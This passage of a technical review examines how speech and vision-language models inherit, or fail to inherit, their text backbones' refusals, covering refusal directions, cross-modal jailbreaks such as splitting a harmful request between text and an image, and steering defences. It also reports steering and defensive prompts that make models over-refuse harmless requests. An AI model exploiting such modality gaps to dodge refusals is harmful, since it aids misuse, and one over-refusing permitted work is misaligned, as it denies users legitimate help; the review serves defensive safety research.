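| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 0.87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0.00 |

(Foo and Lee tested Audio Flamingo 3 on the same requests they used to compute its direction, so its change in $G$ isn't comparable with the others.)

Subtracting each model's change in $G$ from its average explains some of the last column. Ultravox would still have a $G$ of about 5.4 after removal and DeSTA2.5 about 2.2, so both would probably still open with a refusal, while Qwen2.5-Omni ends up near zero. These estimates are rough because the averages and changes come from separate runs. A model that opens with "Sure" also doesn't always go on to give a harmful answer. Among Qwen2.5-Omni's answers after removal, the sign of $G$ matched a judge's reading of the full text only 70% of the time.

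Foo and Lee used only synthetic speech. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector held for three other synthetic voices in Qwen2.5-Omni.

### One backbone family, different refusal rates

Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful request in this test and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%, although both use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone. The rates are consistent with a sample of 60 requests, of which Audio Flamingo 3 refused 41. A gap of 19 requests is too large to explain by chance. The gap between Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 would be only two requests, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Roh and colleagues also measured more harmful answers from Audio Flamingo 3 than from Qwen2.5-Omni before they fine-tuned the models.

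The name of a backbone is therefore a poor guide to how often a derived model refuses spoken requests. One model may have started from base Qwen2.5 and the other from the instruction-tuned version. They were also trained differently, and one model's training data may have contained more refusals. In both models, removal had its largest effect inside the language model, so models can refuse at different rates even when refusal depends on the same component.

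Foo and Lee dropped a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, before studying its activations because it refused almost nothing. This is reasonable for an experiment about what refusals depend on, but it excludes the kind of model most useful for studying failed inheritance. If LLaMA-Omni refuses harmful typed requests, its refusals survived adaptation and speech fails to trigger them. If it doesn't, the builder may have started from a model with little refusal training or damaged the refusals during adaptation. A researcher could compute a refusal direction from typed requests and test whether harmful speech moves the activations along it. Several teams have run similar tests with images.

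### Images that make a request look safer

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared requests that came with an image with versions in which a caption replaced the image. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the middle layers, the classifiers were about 90% accurate for text but only about 65% accurate for images.

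When given the images, a classifier trained on text labeled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. The images had moved the activations toward the side where harmless text requests lie. The shift pointed more directly toward that side for requests the model answered (a cosine similarity above 0.7) than for those it refused (below 0.2). Even blank images moved the activations this way.

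The captions may account for part of the difference. A vision-language model was given the request before it wrote them, so a caption could name something harmful that is hard to make out in the picture. The activations for the image would then look safer because the model being tested failed to recognize the harmful content, rather than because of a problem with refusal.

Zou's own attack results also fit the explanation only partly. If images generally make requests look safer, any picture should raise attack success. Across the five models tested, attack success averaged 46.6% for text, 44.8% with a generated picture and 69.0% with an image containing the harmful words in writing. Generated pictures had large effects in both directions that don't show in the average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they raised attack success for illegal activity from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered it for malware from 59.6%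 to 18.8%.

Newer models can do the opposite. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a blank image made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more, and Li's ten models all refused written requests more often than harmful scenes. Attaching an image encoder therefore does not always cause a shift toward the safe side.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, measured how images shifted activations at three layers in each of five models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral 12B. Harmless and jailbreak images shifted them in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in every case. The direction mostly reflects the presence of an image rather than what it shows. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak images moved the activations further in the same direction than harmless images did.

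The shift overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction computed from text. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.35, so about an eighth of the shift, measured by squared length, lies along the refusal direction. Reversing the shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals of jailbreak requests from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random change of the same size had no effect, so the shift does contribute to the lost refusals.

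The size of that effect depends on how refusals are counted. Yin's team first looked for typical refusal words at the start of each answer. By that measure, reversing the shift raised refusals by an average of 41 points across all 15 combinations of model and layer. When a language model judged the answers instead, the increase was only 8 points, because the judge already classified 81 to 95% of the original answers as refusals. The two measures agreed on only 43% of the labels. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore be a change from soft refusals to standard ones.

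A refusal direction also describes some models better than others. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three vision-language models to be cautious and studied the harmless questions they then declined. The activations for declined and answered questions were clearly separate in Qwen3-VL-8B but largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision. These weren't safety refusals, but the result is a reason not to assume that different models share the same internal structure.

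### Requests split between text and another input

A request can also be split across modalities. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put each of 520 harmful requests into 11 forms. Some forms gave the whole request as text, speech, or writing in an image or video. Others split it, so that, for example, the text asked how to make the thing in the image, and the image contained the word "bomb". Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the whole requests and about 75% of the split ones. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused about 50% of the split requests.

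To follow the refusal signal through the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they computed the difference $v$ between the average activations for harmful and harmless text, and scored each input by

$$p(x) = \frac{(h(x) - \mu_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The average harmless text request scores 0, and the average harmful text request scores 1. The request at (2, 6) in the worked example would score 0.92.

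The signal for requests in one piece stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. For split requests, it climbed to about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7. In Foo and Lee's results for the same model, removing the direction had little effect at layer 8, began to matter at layer 14 and had its largest effects from layers 15 to 18. The signal for split requests therefore seems to weaken before it reaches the layers on which refusal depends most.

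Wang and colleagues also computed a separate harmful-minus-harmless difference for each form. For split requests, this difference was 45 to 72% as long as the one for text, with a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.86. By their calculation, the change in length accounts for 88% of the variation in the signal and the change in direction for 10%. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests in roughly the same direction, but by a smaller distance. In the two-number example, the gap between the averages would shrink from (3, 4) to something like (1.5, 2).

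Splitting a request also makes it harder to understand. The model has to connect "the thing in the image" with the word "bomb", and if it sometimes fails, the refusal signal should be weaker. The team argues that the meaning is preserved, because in the deeper layers the activations for split requests had a similarity of about 0.90 to those for the text versions. This is weak evidence, since two prompts in the same chat format can have similar activations without meaning the same thing. The comprehension questions that Pan and colleagues used would have been a better check.

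### Inherited but not triggered

These results fit the idea that a derived model can inherit the refusal mechanism but fail to refuse a harmful request in a new form because the input doesn't activate that mechanism.

There is good evidence that the language model's refusal mechanism remains in several derived models. Foo and Lee found a single direction that refusals of both text and speech prompts depend on, and Li and colleagues found that the neurons behind refusals of text prompts also affect refusals of image prompts.

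In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-text inputs fail to trigger refusal. They computed a refusal direction $r$ from text requests and a drift direction $g$ from the average difference between text requests and the same requests in other forms. They then removed the part of $g$ that lay along $r$, making the two perpendicular. In three recent models, harmful requests that had drifted further along $g$ got more harmful answers, and refused and answered requests became harder to tell apart along $r$.

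When Guo and colleagues subtracted some of the drift, the models generally gave fewer harmful answers. This doesn't directly add any refusal signal, because $g$ is perpendicular to $r$ at the layer where they subtract it. The signal instead grew in later layers, and it grew much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A model with no machinery for refusing could hardly respond this way to the removal of an obstacle. (Whether steering of this kind makes a good repair is a separate question, since subtracting too much drift made the models worse at ordinary tasks.)

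The correction may instead work by adding a signal of harm that the model had missed in the image. The drift comes from pairs of harmful requests, so subtracting it moves an image request toward the activations of harmful text. In some text models, harmfulness and refusal lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so removing $r$ from $g$ may leave plenty of information about harm. On this reading, the model would still be able to refuse but would fail to recognize the harm. Zou's 65% classifier accuracy for images supports this, at least for older models. These cases would differ from the models that Roh and colleagues fine-tuned, which kept some ability to recognize harmful requests but stopped refusing them.

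None of these image and combined-input studies measures the original backbone either, so they can't show where a retrained model's refusal mechanism came from. In Lee's experiment, LLaVA-1.5's training recipe weakened refusals of typed requests, so the model's failures to refuse requests with images can't all be explained by an intact mechanism that the images didn't trigger.

MiniGPT-4 is a clearer case because its developers trained only a projector and left the Vicuna backbone frozen. In Zou's tests, it failed to refuse 52.7% of the requests when they were given as text and 72.0% when an image contained the harmful words. Vicuna's refusals were already weak, but adaptation can't have damaged them. The 19-point increase must come from how the model handles the image, including any failure to read it, or from the different wording of the accompanying question.

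## Helpfulness and human preferences after adaptation

Most people who use a chat model never send it a harmful request. They care whether it follows instructions, explains things well and admits when it doesn't know. The backbone's developer also trained for these qualities, but they carry over unevenly after adaptation. LLaVA-style image training seems to preserve most of a model's knowledge but make its written answers worse. A speech model can answer in much the same way as its backbone if its builder trains for that, but speech models still tend to answer spoken questions less accurately than typed ones.

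### How preferences become scores

The basic measurement is a pairwise judgment like those used in preference tuning, but the two answers come from different models and the judge doesn't know which model wrote which answer. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most researchers use a language model such as GPT-4 instead. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups on a scale of 1 to 10. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as a word limit, so it needs no judge.

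*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for voice assistants, using real and synthetic recordings with varied speakers, surroundings and content. The benchmark covers general knowledge, instruction following and safety, according to *SOVA-Bench* (2025). But it scores only the text of the reply, as *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) points out, so unclear speech would not lower an assistant's score.

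Researchers test whether a vision-language model admits ignorance by asking about objects that aren't in the picture, or questions that the picture can't answer. The VizWiz test set contains some of these questions, and *Prismatic VLMs* (2024), a study of design choices in vision-language models, includes VizWiz for that reason.

### What image training did to Vicuna's answers

In *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, Li, Lin and Pei (2024) compared LLaVA-1.5 13B with its backbone language model on text-only requests, then tried several ways to restore the performance lost in visual instruction tuning.

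| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 6.57 | 81.4% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 5.99 | 79.3% | 36.3 |
| trained further on Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2% | 36.5 |
| trained further on its own best answers | 6.22 | 74.9% | 38.0 |
| trained further with DPO | 6.73 | 86.4% | 41.2 |

After image training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored lower on MT-Bench than the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which scored 6.17. LLaVA's drop on AlpacaEval is small enough to be due to chance. Attaching an irrelevant photograph to each MT-Bench question lowered its score only slightly further, to 5.92, so most of the drop on that benchmark comes from the training rather than the presence of an image.

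To repair LLaVA's text scores, the team took about 5,000 questions about images and had LLaVA write four answers to each. Google's Gemini rated every answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The answer with the highest total became the preferred one, and the rejected answer had to score at least 2 points lower. Training LLaVA on these pairs with DPO raised both text scores above Vicuna's, although every training question came with an image.

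Ordinary training on answers that Gemini wrote for the same questions made the model much worse at text. This suggests that the choice of answers, and how the model learns from them, matters more than the images. But the team used a learning rate eight times as high for ordinary training as for DPO, which may explain some of the difference.

The team also deliberately swapped winners and losers in some of the pairs. With a quarter swapped, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.73 to 6.35, and with half swapped it was 6.26. They take the decline as evidence that Gemini's ratings contain a real signal, which is fair. But with half the pairs swapped, the labels carry no information about which answer is better, and the model still gained 0.27 over LLaVA's 5.99. More than a third of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with preferences. (The team ran each benchmark once, so some of it could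 also be noise.)

Calling these human preferences is also hard to justify, because Gemini labeled the data and GPT-4 judged the results. When the team compared Gemini's ratings with people's choices on 500 examples from another dataset, the correlation was below 0.1, which the team attributes to the subjectivity of the human choices. The team reports that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, so its scores are some evidence of what people prefer, but nobody asked users whether they preferred the repaired model.

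### Correct answers and good answers

Lee and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 Chat's average on text benchmarks was the same before and after image training. This can be consistent with the results above, because the two teams measured different things, and a model can keep its knowledge while getting worse at presenting it. The questions in Lee's seven benchmarks all have a correct answer, so a model that replies "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital gets full marks. A similarly brief reply to an MT-Bench request for a blog post would be a poor answer.

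The training data makes this explanation more plausible. LLaVA-1.5's data includes many image questions with answers of a word or two, unlike the original LLaVA's. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) found that an original-style LLaVA 13B scored 79.6 on a set of open-ended text questions, compared with 79.9 for Vicuna. It attributes this partly to the long answers and complex reasoning questions in the training data. *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* (2023) describes the opposite case, where training on the raw annotations of image datasets made a model's answers less polite, and proposes rewriting the annotations first. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that even the LLaVA data with long answers contains no explicit instructions about answer format, so a model gets no practice following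 them.

Format doesn't explain everything, though. Lee's average was unchanged, but trivia scores rose from 55.7% to 58.6% and grade-school math scores fell from 17.8% to 16.3%. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) also reports that reasoning generally got worse while performance on common-sense questions improved. Stronger backbones lost more, and the choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of image dataset.

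Some of the loss would happen with any further training. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compares two training runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on images with text and one on text alone, with the same number of steps and settings. The text-only run lowered the model's IFEval score by about 5 points. In the image run, the score stayed between 34 and 44.

Builders often mix text-only examples into the image data to limit the damage. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, used a mix with 17% text. This reduced the drop in Basque text performance but left a considerable gap to the backbone. Alibaba avoided the problem by mixing text, images and audio early in pretraining. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), a text-only model scored 81.24 on the knowledge test MMLU, and a matched model trained on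 all three scored 81.69. However, MMLU is multiple-choice, so these scores, like Lee's average, are weak evidence about the quality of written answers.

### Training speech to get the text answer

A builder can also train a system to match the backbone's own answers. *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes DiVA, a model trained this way with a frozen Llama 3. Like the distillation method in BLSP-KD, DiVA's method needs only recordings and transcripts. Its training used about 3,500 hours of Common Voice recordings.

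For each recording, the encoder and projector produce $Q$ audio vectors, and the transcript has $N$ tokens, where $N$ is smaller than $Q$. Training minimizes two distances:

$$L_{\text{in}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert t^{\text{text}}_n - t^{\text{audio}}_{Q-N+n} \rVert_2, \qquad L_{\text{out}} = \lVert h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{audio}} \rVert_2$$

The first pulls the last $N$ audio vectors toward the word vectors of the transcript. In the second, $h$ is the vector from which Llama 3 predicts the first token of its answer. That prediction step is frozen, so if $h$ is the same for speech and text, every possible first token has the same probability whether the request is spoken or written. Held and colleagues match only this first token, to save computation, and rely on the frozen model to continue the answer properly.

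Both losses were necessary. With $L_{\text{in}}$ alone, the model often wrote incoherent text. With $L_{\text{out}}$ alone, it answered spoken questions well but ignored typed instructions that came with them. When told to translate a recording, it replied in the right language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full method. A builder who used only $L_{\text{out}}$ could get an assistant that ignores its system prompt.

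Held's team then ran a user study, which is rare in this literature. They asked 53 people to record something they would say to an AI assistant and to choose between answers from DiVA and Qwen2-Audio, without knowing which model gave which answer. DiVA won 374 of 522 comparisons (72%), and 41 of the 53 people preferred it most of the time.

The result is convincing as a comparison of two products, but less so as evidence about the training method. DiVA uses Llama 3 and Qwen2-Audio uses a Qwen model, so people may have preferred Llama's style. Measuring how much of Llama 3's appeal DiVA kept would have required including Llama 3 itself in the comparison, answering from transcripts.

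DiVA's mistakes are the better evidence of inheritance, because Llama 3 has the same specific faults and it is hard to explain the match otherwise. Llama 3 will generate arguments that almost any text is humorous or sarcastic, even when it is obviously serious, and DiVA answered "yes" more than 90% of the time both when asked about humor and when asked about sarcasm. When asked to translate into Chinese or Japanese, both models tend to write in the Latin alphabet.

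*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) lists several later methods that extend this approach, including SALAD, which also matches the predictions for speech to those for text. In X-OPD and CORD, the speech model learns from its own answers, with the text model's predictions as the target.

### The same question typed and spoken

*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) adapted four models to speech and compared each original backbone's scores on typed questions with the adapted model's scores on typed and spoken questions. Scores on spoken questions were on average 25% below the backbone's scores on typed ones. About a third of the decline (8.79%) came from damage during fine-tuning, which also lowered scores on typed questions. The rest (16.46%) came from the difference between typed and spoken input.

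Additional training can narrow the gap between spoken and typed performance. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after such training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.84% on spoken reasoning questions and 78.56% on the same questions typed. A 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-4-multimodal scored 79.80% on spoken questions and 83.82% on typed ones. Its spoken score after training was higher than its typed score before training (78.39%).

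*Speech-IFEval* (2025) comes closer to measuring helpfulness than tests with correct answers do, because it measures whether a speech model follows instructions and excludes how well it perceives speech. LTU-AS and SALMONN, two older models trained with LoRA, had forgetting rates of 54.9 and 50.2 relative to text-based reference systems, so LoRA did little to prevent forgetting. DeSTA2, the predecessor of DeSTA2.5, kept an instruction-following rate of 89.23 with a training method designed to prevent forgetting.

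Bringing speech vectors closer to text vectors doesn't guarantee the same answer, as *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) suggests. In an extreme case, Held's team trained with $L_{\text{in}}$ alone, and the distances became small but the answers were still poor.

### Does an instruction-tuned backbone help?

An instruction-tuned backbone can already chat, but that may not help it understand images. *Prismatic VLMs* compared Vicuna 1.5 with the base Llama 2 model it was tuned from and found no significant difference on image benchmarks (p = 0.35). In the examples its researchers read, the Vicuna version was wordier and more likely to describe things that weren't in the image.

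However, the plain Llama 2 version also learned to chat, because both versions' training data included 40,000 text conversations with ChatGPT, some of them with polite refusals. Without those conversations, benchmark scores hardly changed, but the Llama 2 version produced openly racist answers when prompted. Builders therefore can't tell from the usual image benchmarks whether refusals and manners are missing.

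Newer backbones give a similar result. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing Vicuna with Qwen2-7B improved image classification about as much as replacing it with Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) suggests that whether a base or instruction-tuned backbone is better depends on the amount of image data. In curves fitted to results from many backbones, instruction-tuned models start with an advantage but benefit less from additional data. As backbones get stronger, the capacity to absorb image data declines 1.33 times as fast in instruction-tuned models as in base models. Base models therefore perform better with plenty of data, while instruction-tuned ones remain competitive when data is scarce. By this account, Vicuna was a reasonable choice for LLaVA's 158,000 examples, and a company with a trillion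 multimodal tokens would probably do better to start with a base model and instruction-tune it afterwards.

All of these comparisons measure accuracy on images. *Speech-IFEval* found notable weaknesses in instruction following among speech models that had to learn it during speech training instead of getting it from the backbone. This favors starting from an instruction-tuned model, at least for builders who can't redo the tuning.

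### Merging in preferences about text

If a model and a text-only reward model come from the same ancestor, a builder can try to combine them without training. At National Taiwan University, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, did this with Llama 3.2 11B Vision and a reward model trained on comparisons of text answers. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. For the layers they share, one of the merging methods is

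$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{vision}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \lambda(\theta_{\text{reward}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the common ancestor and $\lambda$ sets how much of each change to keep. (The paper's formula leaves out the first term, apparently by mistake.) The merged model keeps the image encoder and takes its final layer from the reward model, so it outputs a score for an answer instead of text.

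The team tested it on pairs of answers about images, where the judge has to pick the better one.

| Judge | All pairs | Pairs about hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| text reward model | 38.9% | 31.4% |
| random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| merged, simple average | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| merged, best method | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| merged, best method, image withheld | 44.5% | – |

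The best method adds a step that randomly drops part of each change and rescales the rest. The merged model performs much better than either parent, and this gain disappears without the image. The merged model therefore does combine the two skills, although it is still wrong in two out of five cases.

The builder gets a judge, which improves the assistant only indirectly. When Llama 3.2 Vision wrote eight answers to each question about text in a photograph, the merged judge chose a correct one 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random pick. On a set of harder exam questions, the judge barely beat a random pick, and it did better without the image. The team did not use the judge for reinforcement learning.

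### What preferences about text leave out

The text reward model scored 31.4% on hallucination pairs, far below chance. It couldn't see the images and usually preferred the wrong answer, probably because the false descriptions were more detailed or better written. Text comparisons can teach a model what a good description sounds like, but they contain no information about whether the description matches the image.

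Adding images to the comparisons doesn't necessarily fix this. *mDPO* (2024) ran DPO on 10,000 comparisons about images, then again with the images removed, and the two models scored about the same on a hallucination test. The model trained with images had evidently learned which answers sound better without using the images, and the same may be true of the DPO gains on MT-Bench.

Tone of voice presents a similar problem. If one person says "Great, another meeting" cheerfully and another says it sarcastically, the transcripts are identical. DiVA's training therefore sets the same target for both recordings, and the model can reach the lowest loss by ignoring tone. None of the four speech models that Held's team tested detected sarcasm significantly better than chance. DiVA beat the others at recognizing emotions, but speakers often also reveal their emotions in their words. A builder who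 wants the assistant to respond to tone needs comparisons in which the same words call for different answers depending on how they are spoken.

The backbone's text preference data also doesn't teach it to take turns, because every comparison is between replies to a finished message. A voice assistant has to judge whether a one-second pause is the end of the question, and whether to stop talking when the user says "mm-hm". VoiceBench scores only the text of the reply, so an assistant that keeps talking over the user could still do well on it.

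## Methods for restoring refusal of image and speech requests

A model learns little about tone of voice from text training, but that training may help more with refusals. Several teams have tried to make derived models apply the backbone's text refusals to images and speech, instead of fine-tuning on harmful images as in VLGuard.

### Subtracting the effect of the image

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Shang and colleagues proposed an early method for restoring refusal. They tested three vision-language models built on Vicuna. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the test requests when they were text only and 61.5% when each came with a harmless photograph.

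The team's explanation is that any image moves the model's activations out of the region where Vicuna learned to refuse. They estimate this shift using an image with no content, then subtract it while the model runs:

$$h^* = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $h_{\text{image}}$ is the activation for the request with its real image, $h_{\text{text}}$ for the request alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ for the request with the meaningless image. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the shift to remove. The method applies the correction in every layer, at the last position of the prompt. One version computes the shift separately for each request, which takes extra runs of the model. Another version needs less computation because it uses a single direction computed in advance from many requests.

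Harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA fell to 3.2% with the per-request version and 5.4% with the shared direction. The model's accuracy on science questions dropped by about 2 points. It began to malfunction with $\alpha$ at 2 instead of 1. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal.

The safety test strongly favors this method because the test requests state the harm in words. If the user attaches a blank image, $h_{\text{image}}$ equals $h_{\text{blank}}$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the formula reduces to $h_{\text{text}}$, the activation for the typed request, which the model usually refuses. An unrelated photograph is nearly the same case, and deleting the photograph would have worked about as well. The correction is supposed to keep whatever is specific to the picture, but the test doesn't measure whether a harmful picture would trigger a refusal.

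*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) makes a similar diagnosis but intervenes during training. Its method retrieves a text related to each image and uses it to guide the image's activations toward those of text.

### Amplifying a refusal direction learned from text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, from June 2026, describes a method called MARS that pushes a model toward refusing inputs that look unsafe. The researchers compute a refusal direction $d$ from 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed requests. They first tried amplifying a new input's projection onto this direction, $h \cdot d$, which is the obvious estimate of whether the input is unsafe.

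Steering made the models refuse more harmful images, but often harmless ones too. Steering at one layer of Gemma 3 made it refuse 96.4% of harmless images. Image activations share a large component that reflects only the presence of an image, and this component lies partly along the refusal direction.

The two-number example from the discussion of refusal directions shows the problem. In that example, $d$ was (0.6, 0.8), and the average reading was 1.4 for harmless typed requests and 6.4 for harmful ones. Suppose a holiday photo has the activation (4, 3). Its reading is 4.8, which is closer to the harmful average, so steering would push its activation toward refusal. A photo of someone assembling a bomb, at (5, 5), has a reading of 7.0.

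To correct for this, the researchers feed the model 128 randomly colored images, which look like pictures to the model but have no subject, and subtract their average activation $\mu$. If that average is (4, 4), the holiday photo becomes (0, −1) with a reading of −0.8, and the bomb photo becomes (1, 1) with a reading of 1.4. MARS leaves inputs with negative readings alone and pushes the others. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its rule amounts to

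$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \rho\, d & \text{if } (h - \mu)\cdot d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of the two text averages. The size of the reading cancels out of the researchers' formula, so an input barely above zero can get as strong a push as an obviously harmful one.

Part of the problem with the uncorrected version may be that zero is an arbitrary threshold, since even harmless typed requests have a positive reading in the example. But the drift toward refusal also contrasts with Zou and colleagues' finding that images moved activations toward the harmless side in older models. The drift may be related to the over-refusal with blank images that Zhang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-VL-8B.

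The correction worked almost as well with eight colored images as with 128. The researchers chose the layer for each model using typed requests and the colored images, without any harmful pictures. They then asked five models to caption harmful and harmless photos, and gave four of them harmful videos with innocent-sounding questions. The table shows results before and after the correction.

| Model | Harmful photos refused | Harmless photos refused | Harmful videos refused | Exam questions with images (MMMU) |
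|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | – | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

This is an impressive result for Qwen3-VL, but Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its exam score, although the abstract describes the method as preserving ability. The researchers attribute the loss to modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6% of harmless photos, so a low refusal rate on captions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will still answer harder questions. Refusing to caption a violent photo also isn't always an improvement, for instance when the user is a content moderator.

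The refusal rates come from a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can exaggerate the safety gain. On HADES, a set of jailbreak images, the researchers also used Llama Guard to rate the safety of the answers. Qwen3-VL's refusals rose from 62.0% to 98.3%, but its safe answers rose only from 92.0% to 99.6%, so most of the new refusals replaced answers that were already safe. Gemma 3 benefited much more, with safe answers rising from 37.4% to 82.1%. After the change, 88.3% of InternVL3.5's answers contained a refusal phrase but only 79.8% were rated safe, so at least 8% contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe.

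### Steering audio models

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026, first appeared October 2025) studied two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. Before designing their own method, they tried two standard steering vectors, and both made Qwen2-Audio less safe.

One vector pointed from the average activation for harmful speech to the average for harmless speech. Adding it raised Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate on a set of spoken requests from 51.6% to 84.0%. The team concludes that the activations for harmful and harmless speech are too far apart for steering between them to work.

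A simpler explanation is that the vector points the wrong way. It is the reverse of a refusal direction, so adding it should make the model treat harmful requests as harmless and answer more of them. If so, steering works quite well on speech, as Foo and Lee's removal experiments would suggest. The other vector pointed from harmful requests the model had answered to those it had refused, so it should have increased refusals. Attack success rose to 90.8% instead, which is harder to explain.

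SARSteer changes only the typed text that accompanies a recording. The team ran the model on 100 harmful recordings, each with a typed instruction to answer the question in the audio, then repeated the runs with "I cannot assist with that." added to the instruction. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference in activations between the two sets of runs. The refusal signal therefore comes from text, but the method still needs some harmful speech, which the team made with a speech synthesizer.

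Unlike MARS, SARSteer doesn't estimate whether an input is unsafe. It adds the vector to every request, so it has to protect harmless ones separately. The team takes the activations for 100 harmless spoken requests, finds the ten directions along which they vary most, and removes those directions from the vector:

$$v_\perp = v - UU^{\top}v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\, v_\perp$$

The columns of $U$ are the ten directions. They presumably carry much of what distinguishes one harmless request from another, so the push should leave that content intact. The model may still refuse harmless requests, because they receive the rest of the push. But when the team left this step out, attack success was similar and the balance between correct and mistaken refusals was worse.

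To measure over-refusal, they had a language model rewrite each harmful request as a similar harmless one. "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became a question about obtaining an official one. They combine the two refusal rates into a balanced score:

$$B = \frac{1 + R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

| | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, spoken FigStep requests | 51.6% → 10.8% | 15.6% → 10.0% |
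| Attack success, spoken SORRY-Bench requests | 27.5% → 13.4% | 12.5% → 6.1% |
| Balanced score, FigStep pairs | 70.2% → 80.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% |
| General audio ability, out of 10 | 7.43 → 7.53 | 7.20 → 7.10 |

The balanced score doesn't show how much over-refusal remains. A model that scores 80% could be refusing 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, or all harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. Kimi-Audio's higher score implies that it refuses at most 22.4% of harmless requests.

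The team also tested defensive prompts on both harmful and harmless requests, whereas Roh and colleagues tested their system prompt only on harmful ones. One such prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate from 62.0% to 90.0% on harmful requests and from 21.6% to 63.6% on harmless ones. A prompt needs fewer resources than steering, but this one increased refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones.

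### Training on text and testing on images

A builder who is willing to retrain the language model can still avoid collecting harmful images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, did this with "textual unlearning" on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. They trained a LoRA correction on typed requests alone, minimizing

$$L = -0.5\, L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{keep}}$$

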